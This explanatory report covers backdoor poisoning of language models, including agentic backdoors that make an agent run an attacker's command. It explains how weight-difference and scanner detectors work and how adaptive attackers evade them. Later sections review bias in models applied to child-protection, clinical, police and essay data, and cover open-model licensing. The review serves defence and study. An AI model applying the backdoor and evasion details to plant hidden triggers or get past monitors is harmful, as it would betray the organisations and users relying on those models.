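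Researchers trained 72 generative models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, to test whether poisoned documents could make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of that text, the attacker would have needed about 600 times as many documents.

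The same pattern appeared when they poisoned fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to Llama's backdoor if the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. An attacker could therefore plant a backdoor through the hospital's own dataset, since anyone can post on the forum, although its moderators choose the labels.

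The figure of 250 is easy to overstate. It applies to gibberish output, one of the simplest behaviours to plant. Souly and colleagues didn't test encoders such as RoBERTa, or whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a working assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language slowly weakened as clean training continued.

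A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, took up the question of persistence. They pretrained three models on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then put them through three stages of clean post-training to make agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was supposed to make the agent run an attacker's command. These are the shares of test prompts on which it did so at least once in 32 attempts:

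| Model size (weights) | Trigger is ordinary-looking text | Trigger is a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 attempts gives higher figures than a single attempt would, but an attacker may get many chances. Without the trigger, the agents almost never ran the command. After pretraining, the poisoned models' average benchmark scores were within a point of a clean model's, and the finished agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary command-line tasks.

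The smallest dose Hu and colleagues tested was 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 used in the gibberish experiment. At that dose, the rare trigger produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. So nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to plant a harmful action that reliably survives post-training.

Ordinary-looking triggers may work for the same reason as rare tokens, since a trigger may only need to be rare in the data used for later training. Kurita and colleagues also got a 100% flip rate using the names of technology companies such as Nvidia, which presumably seldom appear in film reviews. An attacker could choose a phrase that is common on a patient forum but missing from one hospital's 8,000 examples.

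A backdoor's trigger can be the length of the input rather than particular words, as in *MetaBackdoor* (2026). After the researchers fine-tuned the model on news classification, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time, while accuracy was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a clean model. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also lists an attack that stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the model, so testing the downloaded model beforehand wouldn't reveal it.

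### Detection by comparison with the original model

A fine-tuned model's weights are mostly inherited, so subtracting the original ones isolates what changed. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, split the difference between the two sets of weights in a layer into separate directions:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The directions $u_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$ represent the biggest changes. As the model runs, software measures how closely the model's internal values align with those directions, learns the normal range from ordinary traffic, and flags any input whose alignment falls outside that range. The method therefore catches someone using a backdoor even if nobody knows the trigger in advance.

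Zhong and Raghunathan report that the detection method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered responses across nine setups, with false alarms on under 1% of ordinary inputs. In one exception it caught only 67%, which they attribute to trigger words that also appeared in the ordinary traffic. It did much better when they repeated the test with different trigger words.

They also tried the method without subtracting the base model's weights. The table shows how many triggered prompts it caught in five poisoned chat models that other researchers had published:

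| Poisoned model | With the base model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 41.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

False alarms rose from under 2% to about 10%, so on models 1 and 4 the second version was worse than flagging inputs at random. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that leftover noise from the models' initial random weights hides the signal. Ogawa and colleagues cite this dependence on the base model as a reason to verify ancestry, because a wrong entry on a model's page would lead the team to subtract the wrong weights.

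Subtracting the parent's weights can miss a backdoor even when the listed parent is correct. If the parent already contains the backdoor and fine-tuning doesn't change it, the backdoor is in both sets of weights and cancels out. The method can therefore rule out a backdoor in a stranger's version of RoBERTa only if the original RoBERTa has none.

A small organisation would also struggle with false alarms. Zhong and Raghunathan prove that the false alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$, where $t$ is the number of directions monitored and $n$ is the number of ordinary inputs already seen. Their settings would mean monitoring 480 directions in a model with RoBERTa's 12 layers. After 8,000 comments, the false alarm rate would only be guaranteed not to exceed about 12%.

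Other researchers look for the trigger in the weight changes. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of what fine-tuning had changed in a small Gemma model. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions, but Bulut couldn't show that it did better than a short rule-based script given the same page. It found more backdoors when it read the results of a test that runs the Gemma model and takes little compute.

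*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports recovering part of the trigger from the weights in 14 of 14 ordinary cases. When the attacker adapted to the method, it succeeded in 0 of 16 cases, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Success in ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch attackers who try to evade it.

### Detection without the original model

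Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) introduced a scanner that works without the parent model or any knowledge of the trigger. It relies on three observations about poisoned models: they show unusual attention to the trigger, they tend to repeat fragments of the text used to poison them, and they often respond to partial or altered versions of the trigger. The scanner collects the fragments and ranks possible triggers.

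Microsoft reports that the detection method worked with few false alarms on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response and may miss other backdoors. It is built for GPT-like models, so the forum team couldn't simply run it on RoBERTa.

Later evidence on the scanner's assumptions is mixed. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes sampling 512 texts from a model whose backdoor responded to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter, rather than to a fixed phrase. Only one text was related, a question about a book title that wouldn't have set off the backdoor. The experiment tested random sampling rather than Microsoft's complete scanner, but it suggests that leaked fragments are less useful for such backdoors. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*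 (2026) supports Microsoft's claim that alternative words can set off a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, however, similar-looking triggers mostly had no effect, so a defender can't rely on an approximate trigger to activate the backdoor.

The most relevant results for RoBERTa come from TrojAI, a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, in which teams competed to sort clean models from poisoned ones. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a detector trained on the weights of example models. Its average AUC on RoBERTa and two smaller encoders was 0.77, which means it would rate a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one about three times in four. On question answering, the hardest task, it did worse on RoBERTa than on the smaller models, perhaps because a larger model has more spare capacity in which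 to hide a trigger. To train such a detector, a hospital would need a collection of similar models that it already knew to be clean or poisoned.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that weight analysis is fast but much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model to an input that would set off a backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI contests, but it takes a lot of computing power. Removing a backdoor without harming the model remains an unsolved problem. Available methods can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be sure the backdoor is completely gone. RoBERTa is easy to replace, so starting again from a trusted copy makes more sense than attempting a repair.

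The programme also found what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns by accident and that someone could exploit in the same way. RoBERTa's tendency to label the single word "gay" as toxic looks similar. The vocabulary search from 2020 could therefore be useful even if nobody has attacked the model. Running it on harmless comments would show which words push them over the toxicity threshold.

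### Evidence of real attacks

The experiments above are strong evidence that weight backdoors are possible, but researchers planted all of those backdoors themselves. Some of the poisoned models are public, including the five in the table above, so finding a backdoor in a downloadable model isn't enough to show that an attacker put it there. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies another public model, Gaperon-8B, which switches from English to French after a Latin phrase. Researchers planted that trigger during pretraining.

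Evidence that attackers use weight backdoors in practice is very weak. Reese and colleagues call the threat real, but the example in their summary, an attacker evading a poisoned intrusion detector, is hypothetical. The confirmed attack on Hugging Face users described earlier, the fake Privacy Filter, used malicious code instead, which is easier to write and takes effect as soon as someone runs it.

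Evidence that released models don't contain backdoors is also weak, because a successful backdoor leaves few signs and current detectors miss some kinds. When Zhong and Raghunathan examined official OLMo, Qwen and Llama chat models using a million conversations, they found patterns such as Qwen's frequent use of emoji. They could have found a backdoor only if its trigger happened to appear in one of those conversations.

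For the forum team, the risk depends mostly on where the model comes from. A copy of the original RoBERTa with a known hash is a fairly safe choice, since an attacker would have had to poison the model before its release in 2019. A ready-made abuse filter from an unknown account is riskier. Its maker could have planted a backdoor in the finished classifier, with no later fine-tuning to weaken it, and could then trigger it by posting on the forum. The likely damage is that some abuse gets past the filter. The same weakness would matter far more in an agent that can run commands on the hospital's computers.

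## What have studies found when these models were tried on sensitive records and writing?

Researchers have tried language models on caseworkers' notes, hospital records, patients' messages, police logs and student essays. Most of these studies found mistakes that would matter in practice, and several found that the mistakes affected some groups more than others. The studies can rarely trace these faults to pretraining, because most lack a comparison such as Steed and colleagues' classifier trained from random weights. The link between a pretrained model and unequal errors is most direct in software that tries to detect AI-written essays.

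Those essay detectors are also the only systems here that were already in public use:

| Records | Models | In use or only tested |
|---|---|---|
| Child protection notes, one US county | Four name finders, SpanBERT, RoBERTa and a random forest | Only tested |
| Intensive care notes, one US hospital | Two clinical versions of BERT | Only tested |
| Reports on US gun homicides | DistilBERT | Only tested |
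| Messages about HIV treatment, Canada | Flan-T5, BERT, GPT-4.1 and others | Only tested, with a chatbot planned |
| Police incident logs, UK | Llama 3 (8B) | Only tested |
| English essays | Seven AI-text detectors, mostly using GPT-2 | In public use, tested on collected essays |

### Names in child protection notes

Field, Coston and colleagues had access to 3.1 million notes from one unnamed US county for *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services* (2023). Caseworkers, supervisors and service providers wrote the notes between about 2010 and 2020. Child protection agencies want software that can search such notes. If a court orders a child's removal from home, for example, a caseworker may need to find a relative who could take the child in, and the official list of family members is often out of date. Software that misses more names in Black families'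 notes could lead to more Black children being placed with strangers.

The researchers took clients' names from county records and checked how often four name finders recognised them in the notes. Two of the four use XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, and differ in the labelled examples they learned from. The table shows the share of first names that each one missed in notes on open and past cases:

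| Name finder | Black clients | White clients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 38.5% | 27.2% | 1.4 |
| NLTK | 18.3% | 13.3% | 1.4 |
| XLM-R, trained on OntoNotes | 4.8% | 2.9% | 1.6 |
| XLM-R, trained on CoNLL-03 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.9 |

The last model's results for the two groups look almost equal as the share of names found, the measure Field and colleagues report (96.2% for Black clients and 98.0% for white clients), but less equal when misses are counted. The XLM-R models miss far fewer names in both groups, but the remaining misses are split less evenly. For full names, the last model missed 2.8% for Black clients and 1.1% for white clients, a ratio of 2.5. An agency should still prefer it to spaCy, which misses ten times as many of Black clients' first names. But even a small gap matters at this scale, because the notes contain 6.7 million instances of Black clients' first names,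 and a gap of 1.75 percentage points means about 117,000 extra misses.

The models tended to miss unusual spellings, such as "Emilie", and names that are also ordinary words, such as "Precious" or "Ruby". Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the spaCy and NLTK tools also have this gap and don't build on a large pretrained language model. The labelled examples used to train the tools to recognise names are a plausible cause. But the two XLM-R models were trained on different labelled examples and have similar gaps, so switching to another standard dataset may not help much.

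Notes about Black families are also more likely to use "whooped" where others use "spanked", partly because caseworkers quote the people they interview, and some of the quotations are in African American English. An agency that ran an abusive-language classifier like those Sap and colleagues studied could wrongly flag such notes more often.

Besides finding names, software must link words such as "she" or "the mother" to the right person so that a caseworker can tell whose drug problem a note describes. This task is called coreference resolution. The study tested systems built on SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, using 200 hand-annotated notes. Systems that hadn't been trained on such notes were too inaccurate to use.

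One model design scored slightly higher on notes about Black families than on notes about white families after extra training on medical notes (43.6 against 41.2 out of 100). After extra training on 100 of the county's own notes instead, it scored slightly higher on notes about white families (68.2 against 66.8). Neither difference was statistically significant.

The researchers worry most that the better system found a larger share of the treatments in white families' notes and a larger share of the problems in Black families' notes. A caseworker relying on it would see more support for white families and more risk for Black families. But the test notes contained only 42 treatments for Black families and 29 for white families, so the gap of 2.2 points amounts to about one treatment. That is a reason to run a larger test, not evidence of bias.

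### Predicting which children will be removed from home

The same county already had a tool that helps staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. It estimates how likely a child is to be removed from home within two years, using records such as earlier referrals and benefits. Field and colleagues tested whether adding the text of earlier notes would make the tool less fair. They concluded that it did not and might even reduce some racial gaps.

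That is true for the whole test group, but most of those children had no earlier notes for the tool to read. The table shows how often it flagged children who were not later removed:

| Children | Text used? | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14,417 | No | 20.8% | 19.7% | 1.1 |
| All 14,417 | Yes | 20.4% | 20.0% | 0.4 |
| 4,133 with notes | No | 33.4% | 30.7% | 2.7 |
| 4,133 with notes | Yes | 43.6% | 37.4% | 6.2 |

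Among children with notes, adding the text more than doubled the gap. It also helped the tool catch more of the real removals, especially for Black children. The share of removals it missed fell from 40.6% to 28.2% for Black children and from 41.5% to 32.7% for white children. Both changes happened largely because the tool treated having notes as a sign of risk, so it flagged more of the families the agency already knew. The study's reassuring summary doesn't settle whether that is fair, which depends on how much harm an unnecessary investigation does.

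Predicting removal from home is also a problem because removal is a decision that people make. If they remove Black children too readily, a tool that predicts removals accurately will reproduce that bias.

These fairness results come from a random forest, a method that combines hundreds of decision trees, so they don't show how fair RoBERTa would be. The random forest used the county's records and the frequencies of 1,000 words. The researchers also tried RoBERTa, but it was less accurate. For children with notes, the random forest had an AUC of 70.2 out of 100 without any text and 72.2 with it. RoBERTa, given the same records and the text, had an AUC of 66.6, which is lower than the random forest's score without the notes.

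This happened even though RoBERTa had extra fill-in-the-blank training on the county's 3.1 million notes. One likely reason is that RoBERTa can read only 512 tokens at a time, or about three average notes, while the average case has 128 notes. It also had fewer than 8,000 training examples with text. Its vocabulary comes from general text and has no single token for "paramour" or "unexcused", so it reads such words in fragments.

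### Clinical versions of BERT

*Hurtful Words* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) provided early evidence that clinical language models can treat groups of patients differently. The researchers started with SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers. They gave it a line adapted from a hospital note, which said that a patient had become "belligerent and violent" and left blank where the patient was sent. SciBERT filled the blank with "hospital" for a white patient and "prison" for a Black one. The researchers had not yet trained it on hospital notes, so this association must have come from its earlier pretraining.

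They then continued SciBERT's training on MIMIC-III, the hospital database that Lehman and colleagues also used, and built classifiers for 57 tasks, such as predicting death in hospital or kidney failure. The classifiers' performance differed significantly by gender, language, ethnicity and type of insurance, often favouring the majority group.

The source of these gaps is harder to trace than the source of the word "prison". Zhang and colleagues froze the language model while training the classifiers, which made any bias in the model unusually likely to affect the classifiers. But about 81% of the patients were white and 84% spoke English, so the classifiers also had far fewer examples of other patients to learn from. The researchers tried to remove information about patients' groups from the language model by training it against a second network that guessed the group from its output. This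 barely reduced the number of significant gaps, which suggests that such information was not the main cause of the gaps.

*Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2022) found that ClinicalBERT, another version of BERT trained on MIMIC-III, associated gender with mental disorders, sexually transmitted diseases and personality traits. The associations were stronger in BioWordVec, an older set of fixed word embeddings. Some of these associations conflicted with the medical literature, so the models can't simply have learned real differences in who gets which illness.

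### Did ClinicalBERT invent its own bias?

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, makes a more surprising argument. The audit took 98 sentences from MIMIC-III, inserted descriptions such as "Black female", and measured how each one changed the probability of words such as "refused" or "agitated". It then checked whether the word was also more or less common in that group's notes:

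$$\text{model gap} = P(\text{word} \mid \text{group}) - P(\text{word} \mid \text{white man})$$

$$\text{notes gap} = \text{rate in the group's notes} - \text{rate in white patients' notes}$$

If one gap is positive and the other negative, the audit counts a contradiction. It reports contradictions in 21 of 32 significant findings, including 12 of 15 for Black patients. These are some of the examples, with rates per 10,000 words:

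| Word | Model's probability for Black patients | Black patients' notes | White patients' notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| requested | Lower | 8.46 | 4.49 |
| declined | Lower | 8.46 | 5.96 |
| refused (women only) | Lower | 15.38 | 7.75 |
| agreed | Lower | 5.38 | 5.17 |
| agitated | Lower | 4.62 | 4.38 |

The evidence doesn't support Soetan's conclusion that these biases mostly arose in ClinicalBERT rather than came from its training data, or the further claim that rebalancing the data is therefore unlikely to be enough.

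The biggest gap in the argument is that ClinicalBERT was not trained only on hospital notes. According to Zhang and colleagues, the clinical BERT models available in 2020 started from BERT or BioBERT, a version trained on biomedical papers. An association that contradicts the hospital notes could therefore come from books, Wikipedia or medical journals. SciBERT's "prison" shows that this can happen. Running the same 98 sentences through the earlier model would test this explanation. If that model also gives "requested" a lower probability for Black patients, ClinicalBERT inherited the association.

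The audit's two gaps also measure different things. Soetan sorted the notes by race using the hospital's admissions records, which ClinicalBERT never saw. If nurses wrote "refused" twice as often about Black patients but didn't mention race in those notes, the word rates would differ by race, but the model would have no way to connect "refused" with the word "Black". Soetan acknowledges that the inserted descriptions may be rare in real notes and that overall word rates ignore context. These limitations could explain many of the contradictions.

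The word rates also seem to come from very little text. Every rate for Hispanic patients is a whole multiple of 4.17 per 10,000 words, and every rate for Asian patients is a whole multiple of 4.76. This suggests samples of about 2,400 and 2,100 words, in which one appearance of a word would give a rate of 4.17 or 4.76. The rates for Black patients fit a sample of about 13,000 words, with "agitated" appearing six times. If it had appeared five times, its rate would have been lower than in white patients' notes, and the contradiction would have disappeared. MIMIC-III contains about two million notes, so a much larger comparison should be possible.

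The number of findings is also unclear. The paper's headline figures use 32, but its methods section and tables give 17. One of the 17 concerns white women and can't be checked, because the published word rates aren't split by sex. Of the other 16, 13 are contradictions, an even higher share than the paper reports. But seven of the 13 would no longer be contradictions if one word were added to or removed from a sample of the apparent size. The appendix and the main table also give different rates for some words. For "compliance", the rate is higher for Black patients in the main table but higher for white patients in the appendix.

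The audit still provides evidence that ClinicalBERT's predictions change with a patient's stated race and sex. It didn't test whether this affects any clinical decision, and it is not always obvious whether a higher or lower probability would be harmful. For example, the audit counts both a lower probability of "agitated" for Black patients and a higher one for Hispanic and Asian men as parts of the same harm.

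### Reports on violent deaths

In *Supervised Natural Language Processing Classification of Violent Death Narratives*, Parker (2025) fine-tuned DistilBERT on police and coroners' summaries of gun homicides in the United States. The classifiers were trained to identify four circumstances, such as whether a police officer fired the shot. Researchers use these records to study violence, so uneven error rates across groups could distort their conclusions about those groups.

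The study is useful because it repeated the training with 100 to 2,000 labelled cases and scored each group separately. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines misses with false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{cases caught}}{2 \times \text{cases caught} + \text{false alarms} + \text{cases missed}}$$

With 500 training cases, the score for police shootings was 0.75 for white victims and 0.47 for Black victims. With 2,000 cases, the scores were 0.83 and 0.79, so more labelled data closed most of the gap. For women, who made up less than 4% of the people police shot, the score rose from 0.34 to 0.67 but stayed well below the 0.84 for men.

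The summary reports racial gaps of 0.2 to 0.25 for classifiers with at least 1,500 training cases. The detailed results have a wider range, from about 0.06 to 0.29, and the favoured group changes from one circumstance to the next. The next table helps explain why. Each cell gives the share of the group's deaths with that circumstance, followed by the F1 score after 2,000 training cases:

| Circumstance | White | Black | Hispanic |
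|---|---|---|---|
| Shot by police | 12.4%, 0.83 | 2.7%, 0.79 | 7.1%, 0.87 |
| Drive-by shooting | 2.6%, 0.55 | 10.1%, 0.70 | 15.8%, 0.61 |
| Other people wounded | 10.4%, 0.43 | 17.2%, 0.64 | 15.0%, 0.71 |
| Shot at home | 46.7%, 0.81 | 18.2%, 0.70 | 18.8%, 0.68 |

In the first three rows, the group with the lowest share also has the lowest score. In the last row, white victims have by far the highest share and the highest score. F1 tends to rise with the share even when a classifier has the same error rates for every group. For example, a classifier might catch 90% of police shootings in every group and wrongly flag 1% of other deaths. Its F1 score would be 0.91 for white victims and 0.79 for Black victims, because police shootings make up a smaller share of Black victims' deaths, so false alarms are a larger share of the cases it flags.

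Parker argues that frequency alone can't explain the differences, because white victims of police shootings get better scores despite being less common in the data than Black victims. But the study's own table lists more white victims (2,197) than Black victims (1,189). Some of the gaps may still be real, because police summaries tend to be shorter for Black victims (a median of 77 words, compared with 102 for white victims) and the circumstances are more often unknown. Checking this would require comparing true and false positive rates for each group.

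Parker leaves open whether the differences come from the summaries or from the classifier. DistilBERT's pretraining could contribute, but the experiment doesn't test that.

### Messages about HIV treatment

The study of HIV messages mentioned earlier, by Ma and colleagues, used models for two tasks. One was to identify what was stopping a patient from taking medication, such as side effects or money trouble. The other was to rate the risk of missed doses. The in-house test that BERT won covered the first task and used sentences from the same sources as the training data. The researchers also collected 1,000 sentences from online forums and a Quebec community organisation's question service. These are the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the categories:

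| Task and model | In-house test | Outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for missed doses, BERT | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reason for missed doses, Flan-T5-xl | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Risk level, Flan-T5-large | 0.79 | 0.57 |

A hospital choosing by the in-house scores would have picked BERT, which performed worse on text by new writers than Flan-T5-xl, a much larger model from Google. The risk score fell far enough to make the model unsafe to rely on alone. Part of the drop may reflect the labels, since the human annotators agreed less often about risk than about reasons.

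Pretraining on medical text didn't help much either. On the in-house test, each clinical model did worse than the general model it was compared with, and on outside data none had a clear advantage. The researchers suggest this is because patients write in everyday language, which differs from journal articles and doctors' notes. This gives the forum team a reason to choose a general model such as RoBERTa, although the study didn't include RoBERTa.

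Ma and colleagues also tested the effect of race and gender. They had GPT-4.1-mini insert descriptions such as "Asian woman" or "Black man" into the outside sentences, then compared the predictions before and after. Flan-T5-xl's answer about the reason for missed doses changed in 162 of 837 sentences (19%), and 18% of GPT-4.1's answers changed.

It is hard to know how much of this is bias, because the main results include no comparison with a neutral insertion such as "a person who owns a dog", which might also change some answers. But the direction of the changes suggests that the descriptions themselves mattered. Of Flan-T5-xl's 162 changes, 106 were to "social situation", the category that covers stigma and relationships. Random changes should have been spread more widely.

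The researchers argue that this could be appropriate, because race and gender do affect the stigma that people with HIV face. That seems too generous as a general defence. If a patient forgets pills while travelling, mentioning that they are Black doesn't make stigma the reason. GPT-4.1's changes are probably more dangerous in practice, since 44% of them were to "none", which means the patient would get no help.

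The study doesn't establish where the associations came from. GPT-4.1 was not fine-tuned on these messages and was about as unstable as Flan-T5-xl, so the effect can occur without fine-tuning on this dataset. The team plans to add its models to a chatbot and a patient portal and test them there with real users.

### Police incident logs

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability in UK Police Incident Logs*, wanted to know how often the police deal with people who are mentally ill, misusing drugs, dependent on alcohol or homeless. A UK force gave them 2,977 incident logs with words that might identify people removed. The logs had to stay on a secure university system with a single graphics card, so the researchers used the version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights.

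Llama had learned the task from American examples. The researchers had run GPT-4o-mini on Boston police reports and fine-tuned Llama on 10,000 of the answers, so Llama could also have learned any mistake that GPT-4o-mini made consistently.

Llama was good at recognising logs with no sign of a problem. When a researcher reviewed 250 passages, more than 96% of its "no evidence" labels were right for each of the four problems. But it found too many problems elsewhere. It sometimes treated a hotel stay as homelessness, a hospital visit as mental illness, or drinking as drug misuse. The table shows the share of incidents with any evidence of each problem, before and after the researchers corrected for such errors:

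| Problem | Model's labels | After correction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4–26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7–6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3–10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1–4.0% |

The correction uses the reviewed passages to estimate how many of the model's labels would survive a human check. For substance misuse, the model labelled 292 incidents "uncertain" and 88 "strong evidence". The reviewer agreed that there was real evidence in 12 of 50 uncertain passages and 29 of 34 strong ones. Applying those shares to the incidents gives

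$$292 \times \frac{12}{50} + 88 \times \frac{29}{34} \approx 70 + 75 = 145$$

This is close to the 150 that Relins and Birks got from 10,000 simulations, which also accounted for chance in which passages were reviewed. About three in five of the 380 incidents flagged for substance misuse were therefore probably false alarms. The correction can fix the total but doesn't identify which flags are wrong. Relins and Birks advise against using the labels to make decisions about individual cases.

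Their estimates depend on one reviewer's judgement, and they had no better standard to check against. The force's staff had marked 358 incidents as involving mental illness, but the model found no evidence of it in 121 of those logs. It also found strong evidence in 220 logs without the mark. When the researchers read some of the logs, many marked incidents were things like prank calls, while a mental health condition was named in some unmarked ones.

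The American training data seem an unlikely explanation for the false alarms. Relins and Birks found no errors they could attribute to differences between American and British usage. In an earlier study, they saw the same over-flagging when they ran several models on the Boston reports without fine-tuning. That leaves pretraining, instruction tuning and the prompts as possible causes. Relins and Birks prompted the model to look for quotations that might indicate a problem, which may have made it more likely to find some. The UK study didn't compare error rates by race or sex, so it doesn't show whether false alarms were more common for some groups.

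### AI detectors and non-native writers

Schools and universities use AI detectors to check whether students wrote their own essays. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven widely used detectors on two sets of human-written essays. One set was 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, from a Chinese education forum. The other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14.

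On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. If 30 honest students wrote like the TOEFL group, a typical detector would wrongly flag about 18 of their essays.

The likely reason is that many detectors use perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens,

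$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is 10 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, and 50 if it gives every token 0.02. Language models tend to write predictable text, so a detector treats low perplexity as a sign of AI. But people with a smaller English vocabulary also write predictable text. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others.

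Liang and colleagues tested this explanation by asking ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The share flagged fell from 61.2% to 11.8%. This is strong evidence, because AI had rewritten the essays and the detectors should have flagged more of them. The opposite experiment is less convincing. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5.2% to 56.7%, but it is arguably correct to flag text that ChatGPT has rewritten.

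The two groups of essays differed in more than the writers' first language. The writers were probably different ages, answered different questions and may have worked under different conditions. The samples were also small. But a similar pattern appeared in a separate check of 1,574 papers accepted by a machine learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by researchers based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity, even after allowing for the papers' review scores.

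A perplexity detector computes its score directly from the pretrained model's predictions, with no fine-tuning in between that could correct them, so the model contributes directly to the error. But this fault is different from the stereotypes in RoBERTa's fill-in-the-blank answers. The model's prediction may be accurate, because a simple sentence can be predictable, and the error comes from treating predictability as evidence of cheating. A detector that used a model trained on better-balanced text could have the same problem.

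The 61% figure can't be used as an error rate for RoBERTa, because most of the seven detectors used GPT-2. RoBERTa fills in blanks rather than predicting the next token, so a detector based on it is usually a fine-tuned classifier. OpenAI released one in 2019, trained to distinguish GPT-2's output from human writing. Such a detector could also misjudge learners of English if its human examples included few of them, but that could be remedied by adding essays that learners wrote themselves to the fine-tuning data.

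The detectors in the study date from early 2023, so current products may have very different error rates. They were also easy to evade. Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT write 31 college admission essays, then asked it to revise them in more literary language. The highest detection rate fell from 100% to 13%.

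## Who is responsible when a model built on open weights causes harm?

Suppose a stranger publishes a version of RoBERTa on Hugging Face that they have fine-tuned to score job applications. A software company builds a product around it and sells the product to the hospital, which uses it to choose nurses for interview. The product then turns out to reject older applicants unfairly. Five parties had a hand in this, and most of the legal duties fall on the two closest to the applicant:

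| Party | EU AI Act | US discrimination law |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, which trained RoBERTa | No duties for a model of this size and type | Probably not liable, as it had no part in the hiring |
| Hugging Face, which hosts the files | Not the provider of a model that someone else uploads | Probably not liable |
| The stranger who fine-tuned it | Few duties, unless the upload counts as a finished high-risk system | Untested |
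| The software company | Provider of a high-risk system | Possibly liable as the employer's agent |
| The hospital | Deployer of a high-risk system | Liable as the employer |

The stranger may have caused the bias with poor training examples, yet they have fewer duties than the hospital, which never saw those examples.

### What the licences allow and disclaim

Hugging Face lists RoBERTa under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the model if they keep the copyright notice. The licence text, reproduced in SPDX's *MIT License*, provides the software "as is", with no warranty that it suits a particular purpose or doesn't infringe other people's rights, and excludes liability for damages "in an action of contract, tort or otherwise". The hospital would therefore be unlikely to recover its losses from Meta. The lack of a warranty against infringement also matters because some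 books in RoBERTa's training text carried notices forbidding copying.

A rejected applicant never agreed to this licence, so it doesn't cancel their rights. They would still have to show that Meta owed them a duty of care, which would probably be hard because the model is general-purpose and Meta gave it away years earlier.

The MIT licence doesn't restrict what people do with the model. Some newer licences do, for example by forbidding military use. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) reports that 12.1% of models on Hugging Face had "responsible AI" licences with such restrictions, compared with 61.5% under ordinary open-source licences. (These figures seem to cover only models that state a licence.)

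Licence restrictions often disappear as people build on a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined two million models and found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent to child, even when the parent's licence is restrictive, as Gemma's and Llama's are. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed models into about 136,000 software projects. They classed 35.5% of the links between a model and a project as licence violations. Only 0.4% of the links from models with AI-specific licences led to a project that kept such a licence.

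The 35.5% probably overstates how often developers broke the law. AI-specific licences replaced by permissive ones account for 85% of the violations, and without them the rate would be about 5%. Jewitt and colleagues treat an AI-specific licence as requiring every application to carry its terms. That requirement may not always apply, because they found the projects by searching code for model names, and a program that only fetches a model by name doesn't redistribute it. Two older sets of compatibility rules, which ignore AI-specific terms, gave rates of 1.1% and 3.2%. An organisation can't rely on the licence shown on a fine-tuned model's page and also needs to read the parent's licence.

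### The EU's compute test for models

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A system is the finished product, such as a hiring tool, and a model is one component of it.

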